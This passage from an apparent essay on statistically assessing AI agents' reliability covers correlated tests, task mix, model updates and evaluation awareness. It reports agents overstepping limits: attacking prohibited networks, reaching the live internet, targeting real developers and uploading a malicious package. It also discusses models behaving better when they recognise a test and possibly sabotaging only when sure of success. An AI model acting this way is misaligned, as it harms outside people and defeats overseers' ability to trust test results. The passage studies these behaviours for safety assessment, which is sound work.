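Some of the UK runs influenced others. One agent posted public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and left accounts and materials that later agents found and reused. The 19 actions are even less independent than the runs, because most belonged to one sustained line of activity. According to XenoSpectrum, agents almost never stopped an attack once they had begun.

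Repeated testing can create a less obvious kind of dependence. Suppose an agent misbehaves every time it attempts certain tasks, which make up 1% of its work, and never on the rest. A tester who runs 300 tasks 100 times each may see 30,000 runs without a failure. The 99 extra runs of each task add no evidence, so the record supports an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate, not 0.01%. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) applies the conservative approach to this problem, so that an assessor need not assume the runs are independent.

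### A different mix of tasks

Some of the UK instructions mistakenly put the network needed for the intended solution out of bounds. XenoSpectrum reports that Mythos 5 tried to attack the prohibited route in 7 of the 10 runs with these instructions. (These are not the same ten runs as those with actions on the live internet.) The result suggests that an agent's conduct may depend heavily on whether the permitted route works, although UK AISI also saw agents overstep when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

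Suppose an agent breaches its limits on 70% of tasks where the permitted route is blocked, and never on other tasks. If the route is blocked on 1 task in 10,000, the agent has a 98% chance of completing 300 tasks without a breach. If it then moves to a company where the route is blocked on 1 task in 50, its breach rate rises 200-fold to 1.4%, even though the agent itself hasn't changed.

A very large record can hide the same problem. After four incidents in which Claude models reached the open internet during cyber security tests, Anthropic searched its transcripts for others. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for possible internet access, and Claude reviewed them and found no other cases as serious. Four in 9.2 million is less than 1 in 2 million, but all four incidents came from tests built by the same partner, in which a mistake had connected the model to the internet. Anyone planning a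 similar test needs the failure rate among the misconfigured runs, which can't be calculated from the overall rate.

Littlewood and Strigini point out that a program's reliability depends on the environment in which it runs. They knew of no way to measure how demanding one environment is compared with another. For agents, a log could at least record what permissions the agent had, which systems it could reach and whether it could complete the task by permitted means. A relying party could then count only the tasks in which the agent had a real opportunity to overstep and did not.

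### Whether a record survives a new version

An update can greatly change how an agent behaves. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports an Anthropic assessment in which Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in roughly 80% of simulated runs, and Mythos 5.1 in about 30%. Anyone who judged the newer model by the older one's record would have been far too pessimistic. An update can also make an agent worse. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair may introduce a new fault, and that the only way to become confident it hasn't is to run the repaired program for a long time.

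Zhao and colleagues extended their method to cover a new version. The assessor states a confidence φ that the new version is no worse than the old, and the method again assumes the least favourable prior that fits. In the earlier example, an assessor with 90% prior confidence needed 830 clean tasks to accept the old version. The table shows how many more clean tasks the new version needs before the assessor can make the same claim about it.

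| Confidence that the new version is no worse | New clean tasks needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 240 |
| 90% | 1,450 |
| 80% | 2,190 |

A doubt of 1% adds 240 tasks to the testing required. At 80% confidence, the new version needs over twice as much testing as the old one did, even though the assessor now has more evidence. Zhao and colleagues found the same with cars, where the new version needed about 170 million miles and the old one 69 million. This happens because the assessor had direct evidence about the old version's design but knows the new one only by comparison. If the original 90% was based on something the update didn't change, such as the payment limit, it applies to the new version too, and 830 new tasks are enough.

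A longer clean record for the old version can even mean that the new one needs more testing. An extremely long record suggests that the old version was exceptionally safe, so the new one could be less safe and still have had no failures so far. As the old version's record grows, it therefore becomes less informative about the new version.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, combine beliefs about each setting separately with beliefs about how the settings compare. In their example, a self-driving car with a clean winter record starts driving in summer, when bad conditions are less common. They calculate that 1,000 clean winter scenarios can replace about 120 summer ones. If the car already has 200 clean summer scenarios, adding the winter evidence raises confidence from 84.4% to 89.9% that the failure rate is below 1 in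 1,000.

In the car example, extra winter driving adds less and less, and the assessor's beliefs about the two seasons limit how much it can add. It would therefore be a mistake to count old tasks at a fixed 12%, treating 30,000 of them as 3,600 new ones. The example concerns one unchanged car in new conditions, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to future work.

For rare serious failures, the safest policy after a change of model is to reset the clean record and keep any design evidence that still applies. Discounting the record makes more sense for small changes, such as a corrected tool description, when the model and its permissions stay the same. Old failures are worth keeping in either case, because the relying party can rerun those tasks on the new version. If the new version passes, the known faults have probably gone, but the relying party has learned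 little about new ones.

### When an agent takes the situation for a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is in a test. If a model behaves better when it recognises one, a clean test record exaggerates how well it will behave in use. Suppose it recognises a share q of tests and never misbehaves in those. Only the other n(1 − q) tests provide any evidence about real work, so the upper bound on its failure rate becomes

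3/(n(1 − q))

With q = 0.8, 300 clean tests provide only as much evidence as 60, and the bound rises from 1% to 5%. With q = 1, the tests provide no bound.

The fall from 80% to 30% between Mythos 5 and 5.1 could in theory come entirely from this effect. If both models were equally prone to cause harm, but the newer one recognised 62.5% of the simulations and behaved well in all of those, it would cause harm in 0.375 × 80% = 30% of runs. Better training is at least as plausible as this extreme case, but we can't tell from the two percentages alone which explanation is right. XenoSpectrum describes a similar disagreement over analyses that Anthropic and UK AISI published on 23 October 2026. Both found much less misconduct in newer models than in Mythos 5. Anthropic suggested that better training may have contributed, while UK AISI could not rule out that the newer models were cautious because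 they recognised a test.

Believing that it is in a test can also make an agent behave worse. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* describes an agent that judged the website it was using to be probably real, but seems to have concluded that the developers it was targeting were part of the exercise. In the four incidents that Anthropic investigated, the model had been wrongly told that it was in a simulation without internet access. An agent that mistakes real people for part of a test may treat them in ways it otherwise would not. This explanation remains uncertain because UK AISI says the evidence on what the agent believed is mixed.

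One remedy is to build tests that models can't recognise. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) reports a test environment whose records none of the tested models could reliably distinguish from records of real use. The scenarios varied how much autonomy the model had and whether it faced replacement, among other things. However, UK AISI acknowledges that a sophisticated model might sabotage work only when confident of success, and that a test offering no such chance would miss it. A model could therefore behave well in every realistic test and still misbehave when it gains wider permissions.

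### Tests before release and behaviour in use

For conventional software, tests have sometimes predicted behaviour in use quite well. Littlewood and Strigini cite industrial cases where engineers chose test cases that were statistically representative of real use, and later operation confirmed their reliability forecasts. The method suited modest reliability goals, because a feasible amount of testing then reveals enough failures to measure reliability.

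The evidence on agents' conduct is less encouraging. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* examines Anthropic's published documents on Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic reviewed the model's conduct for 24 hours before allowing its staff to use it more widely as an agent, but the most concerning behaviour appeared only afterwards, during monitored internal use. Anthropic had been worried about long runs with network access, which are hard to test in a short time.

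Even a well-designed review of that length would miss most rare behaviour. Suppose an agent does something seriously wrong once in every 10,000 hours of work. If 100 copies run throughout a 24-hour review, they accumulate 2,400 hours and have a 21% chance of showing the behaviour at least once. If 1,000 copies then work around the clock for a month, they accumulate 720,000 hours and produce about 72 cases. The forecast would look wrong even though the agent's behaviour had not changed after release.

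An agent's behaviour in one test has been a better guide to its behaviour in another test of the same kind. According to XenoSpectrum, Mythos 5 had also uploaded a malicious package to a real public software library during a different cyber security exercise, and Anthropic rated the two cases as similarly serious. The two exercises exposed the same tendency, but both were capture-the-flag challenges, in which an agent has to break into a system to retrieve hidden data. They therefore provide little evidence of how the model would behave in a sales department.

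The Institute for Security and Technology concludes that developers should rely less on tests before release and more on staged deployment, live monitoring and repeated authorisation. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a version of this for self-driving cars, called confidence bootstrapping. Developers calculate a conservative lower bound on the chance that the cars will run without failure for a limited period, and match the scale of deployment to it. As the cars continue to run without failure, the bound rises and developers can expand the deployment.

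The formula for clean tasks gives a rough idea of how quickly a relying party can extend delegation. With a uniform prior, an agent that has completed 300 clean tasks has a 90% chance of completing the next 33 without a serious failure, so a relying party that accepts a 10% risk per stage could delegate 33 more before reviewing the evidence. But the risk accumulates over stages, and the chance of getting from 300 tasks to 30,000 without a serious failure is only 1%. A serious failure will probably happen at some stage, so each stage has to be small enough, and its permissions narrow enough, for the relying party to survive it.
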